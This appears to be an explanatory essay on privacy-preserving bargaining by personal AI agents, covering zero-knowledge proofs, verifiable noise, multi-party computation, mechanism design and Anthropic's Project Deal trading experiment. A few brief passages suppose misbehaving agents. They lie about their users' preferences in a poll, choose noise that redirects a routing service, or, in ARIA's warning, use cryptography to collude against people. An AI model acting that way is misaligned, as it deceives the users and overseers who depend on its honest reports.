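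Ana's agent could not use a zero-knowledge proof to get her the parking discount for expectant mothers without revealing that she is pregnant, which she wants to keep secret. The proof hides the evidence for a statement, but it reveals that the statement is true. If the garage gave the same discount to pensioners and disabled drivers, the agent could use the same either-or method as for the binary digits to prove that she belongs to one of the three groups. The garage's owner would still have more reason than before to think that she is pregnant, so the agent would have to ask her first.

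The other party to a deal can also give proofs. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (Yao, Barahimi and Ravi, 2026) considers a buyer who wants their agent to check a document before it pays, and a seller who doesn't want to show the document until then. The agent first scores the document in encrypted form and receives its hash, a short value that identifies the exact text. The seller then sends an encrypted copy and proves that a certain key will decrypt it into the document with that hash. The agent locks its payment in a contract that releases the money only if the seller reveals the key by the deadline, and otherwise returns it.

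### Noise that other people can check

Differential privacy gives a dishonest publisher an excuse. Biswas and Cormode (2023), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, point out that whoever publishes a noisy total could pick the noise to suit themselves and blame any discrepancy on chance. They can't disprove this by revealing the noise, because anyone could then subtract it. Biswas and Cormode's solution combines private and public coin flips. In the poll on quiet hours it would work like this:

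1. Each household's agent publishes a commitment to its answer, 1 for yes or 0 for no, and sends the answer itself to the association's secretary.
2. The secretary flips a large number of coins in private, publishes a commitment to each result, and proves that each one is a 0 or a 1.
3. The secretary and the residents then flip the same number of coins in public. Wherever a public coin lands heads, it reverses the matching private one.
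4. The secretary publishes the sum of all the answers and all the coins. Multiplying commitments together gives a commitment to the sum of their contents, so anyone can check this total against the published commitments.

The secretary had to fix the private coins before seeing the public ones and so couldn't control the noise. The residents can't remove the noise because they never see the private coins. The participants can flip the public coins by each committing to a random number, revealing the numbers once everyone has committed, and adding them up. The result is random if at least one participant is honest.

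Noise from coins is less efficient than the Laplace noise that a trusted secretary could add. Biswas and Cormode's formula for the privacy budget with n coins is

ε = 10 × √(ln(2/δ) / n)

With ε at 1.1 and δ at one in a million, the formula requires the secretary to use about 1,200 coins. The secretary subtracts the 600 heads expected by chance, which leaves a total with a standard deviation of about 17 households. A tighter calculation shows that about a tenth as many coins are enough, which lowers the standard deviation to 5 or 6 households. With Laplace noise it would be 1.3.

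Kwon extends the idea to choosing among options. If the association asked each household when quiet hours should start, it could publish a private version of the median answer along with a proof that it had drawn the result with the correct odds. For up to 7,000 entries, Kwon's program produced the proof within minutes, and checking it took less than a second.

In the local model, where each agent adds its own noise, every agent has to supply a proof, which Kwon describes as a high overhead. But in the earlier town poll with ε at 0.1, requiring agents to prove that they flipped their coins honestly would cut the 200 dishonest agents' influence from 10.5 points to 1 point, which they could still gain by lying about what their users want.

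### What a valid proof leaves open

No zero-knowledge proof can show whether an answer about a person was true when someone committed to it, or whether it is still true, because the proof starts from the committed answer. Kwon's method assumes that everyone supplies honest data.

The same gap affects an agent that doesn't lie. Suppose Ana signed her profile in January. After the birth, when a neighbour asks about a late party, her agent can prove that she signed the profile, that it allows late music on Saturdays, and that nobody has altered the entry since. All of this is true, but she no longer wants the music. A false entry that someone else planted before she signed would pass the same checks.

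An expiry date on a permission limits the damage. If Ana's permission for late music had run out at the end of March, her agent would have had to ask her again before it could prove anything to the neighbour. This helps only if she reads what she signs, and each renewal takes some of her attention. Someone still has to compare the agent's answers with her own, as in the two-week test, to find out whether the profile represents her at all.

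### Proving what a language model computed

A user might also want to know which model wrote an agent's replies. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money. The user sees only the text, and its quality is weak evidence of which model wrote it. A proof could show that a particular model, fixed by a published commitment, produced a given reply to a given request.

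*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work and why they take so much computing power and memory. The prover has to express the model's entire calculation as equations between whole numbers. Most of the calculation is very long sums, which the verifier can check in a few rounds of random challenges. For functions that are hard to write as equations, the prover shows that each input and output appears together in a fixed table. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, and these take up far more space than the model itself.

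The time needed to generate proofs has nevertheless fallen quickly. The table converts published results into tokens (words or parts of words) per second. The comparison is rough because the systems ran on different hardware with different security settings.

| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | One A100 GPU |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 0.27 billion | 1.4 | Server without a GPU |
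| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 | One H100 GPU |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | 111 | One H100 GPU |

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve, Anthropic's system, takes 71–93 times as long to produce a proof as a normal server takes to read the same text. That figure is for batches of 24 requests and a model that uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that a Sable proof takes 41–50 times as long as the computation it covers and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. At that rate, proving a task in which Ana's agent read 100,000 tokens of web pages would cost about $1.56, though the longest text tested was 16,384 tokens.

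Her own computer couldn't do this work in a reasonable time. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured proofs for GPT-2, a model from 2019, on 32 processor threads. A proof for 16 tokens took 104 seconds for the smallest version of the model and 526 seconds for the large one.

The proofs also cover less than a user might expect. Both new systems replace the model with a version that calculates in whole numbers. Sable's version picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply but doesn't detect whether the provider cut the reply short. Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops, but it isn't zero-knowledge, so Solberg recommends it for auditors of models whose weights are already public.

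Checking only part of the work takes less computation. Song's system leaves the provider's normal model running and proves a random sample of its calculations. If half of the work is wrong, a sample of 20 pieces misses it about once in a million attempts. A provider could try many times before sending a proof, so in its strictest mode the system takes 105 samples from each of three groups. With the default settings, though, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes an even lighter check. The provider commits to all the intermediate values, then reveals those along one path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full zkLLM proof for the same 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds.

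These systems are better suited to a user checking a provider than to an agent dealing with a stranger. To check a Sable proof, the garage owner would need the text the model received, which for Ana's agent includes her profile. The owner also doesn't need to know how the agent decided to offer 50 euros. A range proof on a signed limit gives the owner the answer they need in a fraction of a second. Song notes that the system doesn't guarantee that outside information is true, so a wrong answer based on an outdated profile could still have a valid proof.

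### Two designs from 2026

Touheed's SS-ZKR (Spatial-Semantic Zero-Knowledge Routing) is for services that pass messages between agents at different organisations. Such a service normally reads a request to decide who should receive it. Under SS-ZKR, the sender's agent would encrypt the request and attach a list of numbers representing its meaning, with random noise added. The service would compare these numbers with descriptions of the available agents and forward the request without opening it. A zero-knowledge proof would connect the noisy numbers to the encrypted request. A marketplace could then send Ana's parking request to garages without learning what she asked for.

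Touheed has not built any of this. Touheed estimates that proving would take 2–30 seconds, and considers this acceptable for messages that can wait but too slow for live negotiation. The privacy calculation also casts doubt on the routing. With ε at 1 and a list of 768 numbers, Touheed expects a similarity of 0.000014 between the noisy list and the original, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The usual approximation gives about 0.004. Both values are much smaller than the similarity that unrelated lists of this length typically have by chance, about 0.036 above or below zero, so the service would be choosing recipients almost at random. Touheed suggests weaker privacy within an organisation and shorter lists, and expects the right recipient to stay near the top of the ranking often enough, but this needs testing.

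The proof also doesn't ensure that the noise is random. It shows only that the noisy list equals the original plus some noise, which the sender chooses. A dishonest agent could pick "noise" that turns a request for one recipient into a request for another, and the proof would still be valid. Public coin flips like those of Biswas and Cormode could prevent this, but they would make the proof more complicated.

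*Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (Roy and Singh, 2026) reports measurements of working agents that negotiate insurance and business purchases on the user's own device, using a small language model. The agents attach to each offer a proof that the price is within the user's hidden limits. Producing a proof took 80 milliseconds on the fastest devices. The agents reached an acceptable agreement 87% of the time on average, over 150 trials at each level of difficulty. An agent that ran entirely in the cloud succeeded in 76% of medium-difficulty cases.

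The proofs' contribution is less clear. A proof that a price lies within limits means something only if the limits were fixed beforehand, since any price lies within some pair of limits. Roy and Singh have the agents commit to their limits in a preliminary check of whether a deal is possible, but they don't explain how the later proofs refer to those commitments, and they don't have the user sign the commitments. The system exposed 14 bits of private information per negotiation, compared with 256 for the cloud agent, though 14 bits are enough to identify one price among 16,384. When the researchers removed the negotiation protocol, including the proofs, the system still exposed 14 bits, so the improvement probably came from keeping the data on the device.

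The system logs the agent's decisions and reasons, and any later change to the log can be detected. In a study with 45 people, access to this log raised average trust from 3.2 to 4.1 out of 5. The study didn't test whether the participants were right to trust the agent more, and an unaltered log can still contain a bad reason.

Roy and Singh tested only controlled scenarios with two parties, and say that a hostile opponent would require further safeguards. They also acknowledge that their measure of privacy leaves out what the other side can infer from the bargaining itself. Suppose Ana's agent offers 40 euros, then 55, then 62.50, each time with a valid proof that the offer is within her limit. The increases are 15 and 7.50 euros, so an owner who guesses that each increase will be half the last can add up the rest and estimate her limit at 70 euros.

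## Reaching an agreement without revealing each side's limits

Haggling can reveal Ana's limit even when no single offer does, but two agents don't have to haggle. Ana would pay up to 70 euros a month for the parking space, and the owner would accept 50 or more. A computation could take both limits and return only a price, so neither side has to show its limit to the other.

### Computing a price from hidden limits

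Secure multi-party computation can produce such a price. Many protocols start by splitting each input into random pieces. Suppose the two agents keep only the last three digits of every sum. Ana's agent splits 70 into 412 and 658, which add up to 1,070 and so leave 070, and sends the 658 to the owner's agent. The owner's agent splits 50 into 289 and 761 and sends the 289 to Ana's. Each piece on its own is a random number, so neither agent learns anything from the piece it receives.

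Each agent then adds the two pieces it holds:

412 + 289 = 701

658 + 761 = 1,419, which becomes 419

When they exchange these results, both can work out that 701 + 419 is 1,120, which becomes 120. Half of that is 60 euros, the midpoint between the two limits.

The agents should first check that a deal is possible by comparing their limits. They split the binary digits of the limits in a similar way and work through them one by one. Additions need no messages, but each multiplication requires the agents to exchange disguised numbers. A comparison therefore takes more communication than a sum, though it is still quick for two prices.

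If Ana's limit is below the owner's minimum, the agents learn only that there is no deal. An owner who could rerun the computation with different minimums would soon find her limit, as with repeated range proofs. Both sides should therefore commit to their numbers in advance and run the computation only once.

Protected hardware can do the same job. Each agent sends its encrypted limit to a program inside the hardware, which returns a price or "no deal". The program can also contain language models that bargain over the starting date and the deposit, which would be far too slow with multi-party computation. But both sides have to trust the chip. The plan for a British research programme, ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), suggests using such hardware now for deals where little is at stake. For more important deals it suggests cryptography, provided that the computation is small or the parties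 can wait. Comparing two prices is a small enough computation for cryptography.

### What the price reveals

Secure computation hides everything except what people can infer from the result. If the price is the midpoint of the two limits and comes out at 60, Ana can double it, subtract her own limit of 70, and learn that the owner would have accepted 50. The owner can work out Ana's limit in the same way and ask for 70 when the contract is up for renewal. Encryption can't prevent this, because both sides need to know the price.

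A less exact price reveals less. If the program rounds the midpoint to the nearest 10 euros and the price is 60, Ana learns only that the owner's minimum is between 40 and 60. The program could also draw a price at random between the two limits. If it drew 63, Ana would learn that the owner's minimum is at most 63, but not what it is.

A proposed price reveals the least when it is set without using either side's limit. Suppose the program offers both sides last year's average rent for nearby garages, 60 euros. If both accept, they learn only that the renter's limit is at least 60 euros and the owner's is at most 60.

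### The reward for a false limit

The midpoint also gives each side a reason to misstate its limit. If the owner honestly enters 50 and Ana enters 56 instead of 70, the price falls from 60 to 53. The owner can likewise raise the price by entering more than 50. But if the owner enters 62 and Ana enters 56, the computation reports that no deal exists, although both would have accepted 60.

In 1983 the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out how far each side would go. Suppose that every limit and every minimum from 0 to 100 euros is equally likely, and that both sides know this. The following reports are then in balance, meaning that neither side can do better on average by changing only its own:

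buyer's report = ⅔ × limit + 8.33

seller's report = ⅔ × minimum + 25

Ana would enter 55 and the owner 58.33, so they would miss a deal worth 20 euros a month between them. When both sides report this way, they reach a deal only if Ana's true limit is at least 25 euros above the owner's.

Drawing the price at random between the two reports still rewards a false report, because the average price is the midpoint, which a false report shifts. The reward disappears only if the price doesn't depend on the reports. Ana then has no reason to refuse a price below 70 or accept one above it. The table compares the rules under the same assumption about limits. A deal is worthwhile if the buyer's limit is above the seller's minimum, and the gain is the difference between them.

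| Rule | Ana and the owner | Worthwhile deals made | Possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, if both were honest | Deal at 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Midpoint, with the reports above | No deal | 56% | 84% |
| Fixed price of 50 | Deal at 50 | 50% | 75% |
| Random price from 0 to 100 | Deal one time in five | 33% | 50% |

The fixed and random prices make it safe to be honest and reveal little, but the two sides miss more deals. Someone other than the two parties must also set the fixed price. If an owner with a minimum of 50 set it alone, he or she would earn the most on average by asking 75, and Ana would refuse.

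### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

No cleverer rule gets around this trade-off completely. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own limit, and a deal might or might not be worthwhile, no rule can meet all four of these conditions:

- They make a deal whenever the buyer's limit is above the seller's minimum.
- Each side does best by being honest if the other is honest.
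- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the deal has to put in money.

In the parking example, to make honesty Ana's best choice without missing any worthwhile deal, the rule must charge her a price that her own report can't change. The owner's minimum of 50 would work, because she would then buy exactly when the space is worth at least that much to her. Likewise, the owner should receive Ana's limit of 70. Someone else would have to supply the other 20 euros every month. An entry fee could cover this, but people who saw little chance of a deal wouldn't pay it. Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that when all limits are equally likely, as in the table, no rule that meets the last three conditions can achieve more than 84% of the possible gains.

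Hiding the inputs doesn't change this, because the theorem already assumes that neither side can see the other's limit. Ana has a reason to enter 55 whether or not anyone can read it, because a lower number brings the price down. She even has a reason to tell her own agent that her limit is 55. That would put a false limit in her profile, and the agent might then turn down a good space elsewhere at 60.

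The problem shrinks when many people trade at once. If 50 drivers and 50 garage owners submit their limits to one market, a single report hardly moves the price, so no one gains much by misreporting their limit. The problem disappears if someone can check the private information.

### Inspecting a secret and forgetting it

*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studies a sale in which checking is possible. An inventor wants money from an investor, who won't pay without seeing the invention. But once the investor has seen it, they can use it without paying. In the eighteenth century, the clockmaker John Harrison showed British officials a clock that solved the problem of finding longitude at sea, then waited decades for the full reward.

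In the model, an invention is worth ω with the investor's help and α₀ω without it, where α₀ is a share that both sides know. Without protection, the inventor reveals nothing and keeps α₀ω. With protection, the sale goes as follows:

1. The investor gives an agent a maximum budget, and the inventor gives another agent the invention. Both agents run inside protected hardware.
2. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and they bargain over the price.
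3. If both accept, the hardware releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor.
4. If either refuses, the hardware deletes the whole session.

The agents split the extra value equally, so the inventor's share is

θ = (1 + α₀) / 2

If an invention is worth 100,000 euros with the investor and 40,000 without, α₀ is 0.4 and θ is 0.7. The inventor receives 70,000 euros and the investor keeps 30,000, so both are better off than without a deal.

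Stephenson and colleagues explain why a zero-knowledge proof would be a poor substitute for an agent that sees the whole product. A proof covers only what the buyer knows to ask about, while the agent can notice whatever else matters. For example, a buyer looking for a forklift might ask for proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds and end up with an elephant, even though the proof was valid.

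The result depends on the strong assumptions that the agents judge the invention well, that they act in their users' interests, and that the hardware keeps the secret. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that attackers sometimes find ways into such chips, and as further protection they would split the secret among machines from several providers. They treat the secret as safe if providers who conspired to steal it would expect to lose more in penalties than they gained. If an invention is too valuable for the penalties to outweigh the gain, the inventor should reveal only part of it.

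Moderate mistakes about the price don't ruin the scheme, because the inventor's agent rejects low offers and the budget limits overpayment. In one example, the most valuable invention is worth 1 and the inventor's share is 60%. The investor's expected gain falls to zero when errors reach 0.4 without a budget limit, or 0.6 with one. This assumes errors are random and no larger for complicated inventions.

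The model avoids the Myerson–Satterthwaite problem because only the inventor has a secret, and the investor's agent can examine it. The same approach would work for a document, a dataset or a piece of software. It wouldn't work for Ana's limit, because no file proves the most she would pay, and her profile contains only the number she gave her agent.

Personal agents could still use inspection followed by deletion. ARIA gives the example of a lender that reads an applicant's financial history, makes a decision, and proves that it has kept no copy. But the lender would remember the decision, and a refusal suggests that something in the history was bad.

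### Bargaining over noise, traffic and building

Unlike the sale of a parking space, which involves one buyer and one seller, a late party affects everyone within earshot. Economists call such effects on other people externalities. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the people involved could settle them privately if bargaining were easy enough and it was clear who held which rights. Bargaining with 200 households is hard, so most places have a general rule about noise instead.

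AI agents might let people bargain with little time and effort. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines agents negotiating over small conflicts all day on people's behalf. (Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) A delivery company's agent would see a fee for driving down a street where residents mind the fumes, and compare it with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour in labour had to get to hospital, the residents' agents would drop the fee at once. A developer who wanted to put up an ugly building would have to offer a price that every homeowner accepted.

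Krier would use money to settle commercial matters such as delivery routes, and equal votes to settle questions of community values. Agents on Habermolt already do something like this voting. Krier's essay lists the character of a neighbourhood among the matters for a vote, but then lets the developer buy the residents' consent to the ugly building. Someone would have to decide which method applies to each conflict, and that decision could matter more than the bargaining.

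Krier suggests that zero-knowledge proofs and differential privacy could let agents communicate preferences without revealing sensitive data. Both can help, but neither can hide the price an agent asks. If Ana's agent has always asked for 5 euros to accept a neighbour's late party and starts asking for 40 in April, her neighbours may guess that she has a baby. A single price for the whole block would reveal less about her.

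*The Coasean Singularity*, a book chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and other economists, proposes a different protection. A job applicant may be afraid to ask about maternity leave because the question suggests she plans to have a child. If all applicants commit their agents in advance to asking every permitted question, the question no longer reveals anything about her. Her agent then passes on only the answers she needs. The protection is weaker if only some applicants use such agents, since an employer can still wonder why they chose to.

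### The residents' bargaining club

One homeowner could demand an absurd sum and block a whole project. To prevent this, Krier proposes a voluntary club in which each resident privately enters the least they would accept, and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. Krier argues that residents then do best by entering their true minimum. An inflated number might prevent the deal, and it wouldn't increase the resident's payment because everyone receives the same price.

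Whether this is true depends on how the club sets that price. Suppose the lowest amounts three households would accept are 100, 200 and 600 euros, and the developer would pay up to 3,000 in total. The table shows what happens if the third household claims its minimum is 900.

| How the club pays | If all are honest | If the third household claims 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Each household gets its own minimum | 100, 200 and 600 | The third gets 900 |
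| All get the highest minimum | 600 each | 900 each |
| All get a fixed 700, if everyone accepts | 700 each | No deal, so nobody gets anything |

Krier's description seems closest to the second row, since every homeowner must agree and all receive the same amount. In that case, Krier's claim holds for the first two households, which gain nothing by exaggerating a little. The third gains 300 euros by exaggerating, because its own number sets the price. No household knows in advance whether its own number will set the price, so each has some reason to exaggerate.

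In the third row, each household does best by being honest, because no household can affect the amount. But a fixed offer can fail even when a deal is worthwhile. If the developer offered 500 euros each, the third household would truthfully refuse, although the three minimums add up to only 900. The club could instead pay each household whatever is left of the developer's 3,000 after subtracting the other two minimums. Households would still do best by being honest, but the payments would be 2,200, 2,300 and 2,700 euros, a total of 7,200, which is far more than the developer would pay. The club therefore faces the same trade-off as Ana and the garage owner, but with more people who can block the deal.

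Krier proposes two further safeguards. The first is to tax residents on the amount they claim, so that exaggerating costs them money. The right rate is hard to find, because a low tax still rewards exaggeration and a high one pushes people to claim too little. The tax would also charge Ana even if her need for quiet is real. The second would make residents who block a project compensate everyone who loses as a result, such as people who would have paid lower rents. But those people would then have a reason to exaggerate their losses.

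*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes a similar point with a model of firms that replace workers with AI. Each firm automates more than is best for the group, because the others bear part of the cost through weaker demand. Easier negotiation solves only problems caused by the difficulty of negotiating, so it would not help here. Even if negotiation were free, an agreement to automate less would collapse because each firm would gain by breaking it.

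### Wealth, useful friction and enforcement

The outcome of bargaining also depends on who starts with which rights. Suppose a neighbour values a party at 50 euros. Ana would want 100 euros to give up a quiet night, but could afford to pay only 20 for one. The party goes ahead if the neighbour has a right to make noise, but not if Ana has a right to quiet. Krier accepts that wealth affects what people can bid, and thinks existing law should be the starting point, with democratic politics deciding any changes.

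Richer users might also have better agents. Krier expects the cost of agents to fall towards zero, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Until then, governments could give people vouchers for agents, as they provide public defenders. Krier would reserve generous vouchers for matters such as voting and health care, not disputes over garage parking, though a basic allowance for any purpose might cover such disputes. Shahidi and colleagues are less sure that costs will fall so far. If an agent bargains better when it has more computing power, its price could rise with the value of the deal.

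The effort that agents remove can show how much someone wants something, as a reader points out in a comment on the Cosmos Institute website, which published Krier's essay. AI has made it easy to send out hundreds of tailored job applications, so employers can no longer tell who is keen. A neighbour who knocks on 200 doors to ask about a party probably cares about it, but an agent could ask all 200 households every week. Krier's essay doesn't deal with this directly. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to bring back a cost, for instance by charging for each post.

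Another commenter worried about enforcement, since someone with a powerful agent might cheat the payment system or bribe the enforcer. Krier relies on courts for serious disputes. For disputes where a lawsuit would cost more than the sum at stake, he suggests reputation scores and automated escrow, which holds the money until both sides have done their part. Escrow works well for a parking fee, but if neighbors agree that a party's music will stop at one, someone still has to check whether it did.

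In a later podcast, *Seb Krier on AGI the Coasean Singularity*, Krier called cheap negotiation on this scale "a big assumption". He thought agents might be able to rearrange meetings within a couple of years, but that bargaining over noise would take longer because city councils would have to adopt it and residents accept it.

Shahidi and colleagues share Krier's starting point but leave open whether people would be better off overall. Agents can compare every offer and keep negotiating for months, since they don't get tired or bored. Companies may respond by making their prices harder to compare. When an agent reveals what its user wants, a seller can use that information to find a more suitable product or to charge that user more.

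ARIA, a British government research agency, is trying to build the secure tools that such bargaining would need. Its Scaling Trust programme has nearly £50 million and borrows Krier's example of the delivery company. In early 2027 ARIA plans to open the Arena, a physical space in Britain where agents will run small organisations that trade, make payments and sell real products. Other teams will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. ARIA intends to score agents on completing their tasks and on following their users' security rules. In one challenge under consideration, two agents would earn points for identifying the items that appear in both their private datasets, and lose points if either learned anything else about the other's data. Multi-party computation can do this, but the agents would have to work that out themselves.

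The programme deliberately does not address whether agents know what their users want, on the grounds that researchers can work on secure coordination separately. A secure agreement could still rest on an outdated preference. ARIA also warns that agents skilled in cryptography might use it to collude against people.

### Agents that traded for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how agents bargain for real people. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let copies of its model Claude buy and sell their belongings. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. Each agent had $100 to spend, and the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel without consulting anyone.

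In the market whose deals counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the goods. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But the short interviews left gaps in what the agents knew, and one agent bought its user the same snowboard he already owned.

The agents had no protocol for hiding their limits. One agent looking for a bicycle announced its whole budget of $100. The seller's agent asked for about $75 for a folding bike that needed repair, and they settled on $65.

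Anthropic ran three other versions of the market to compare models. In two of them, each person had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | Due to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
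| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Share of listed items sold | 6.6 points higher | 5.7% |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 38% |

The average price was about $20, so the stronger model gained its user roughly an eighth of the price, whether it was buying or selling. One buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken bike when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. These gains may be somewhat overestimated. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose their own deals, and Opus may have found better ones.

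People hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06, where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, which could easily be due to chance. They could compare both sets of results, though they didn't know which model had produced each set. An ordinary user has even less information because they see only one result.

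The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading cheap items with colleagues, and nobody was trying to exploit the agents. A larger group might have shown a clearer preference for Opus. But Anthropic notes that a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues also found that stronger models negotiate better.

In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference to prices once Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices. Users of the weaker model could not make up for its weakness by asking for a tougher negotiator. Anthropic acknowledges some tension between this result and another 2025 study, by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's instructions affected how well their agents did.

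A price that neither side can influence might help them more. If the program offers Ana and the garage owner a fixed price of 60 euros, a weak agent can accept it as easily as a strong one, and neither side has to reveal a limit. The stronger agent may still find more garages to choose from. People who use fixed prices will also miss some deals they could have reached by haggling.
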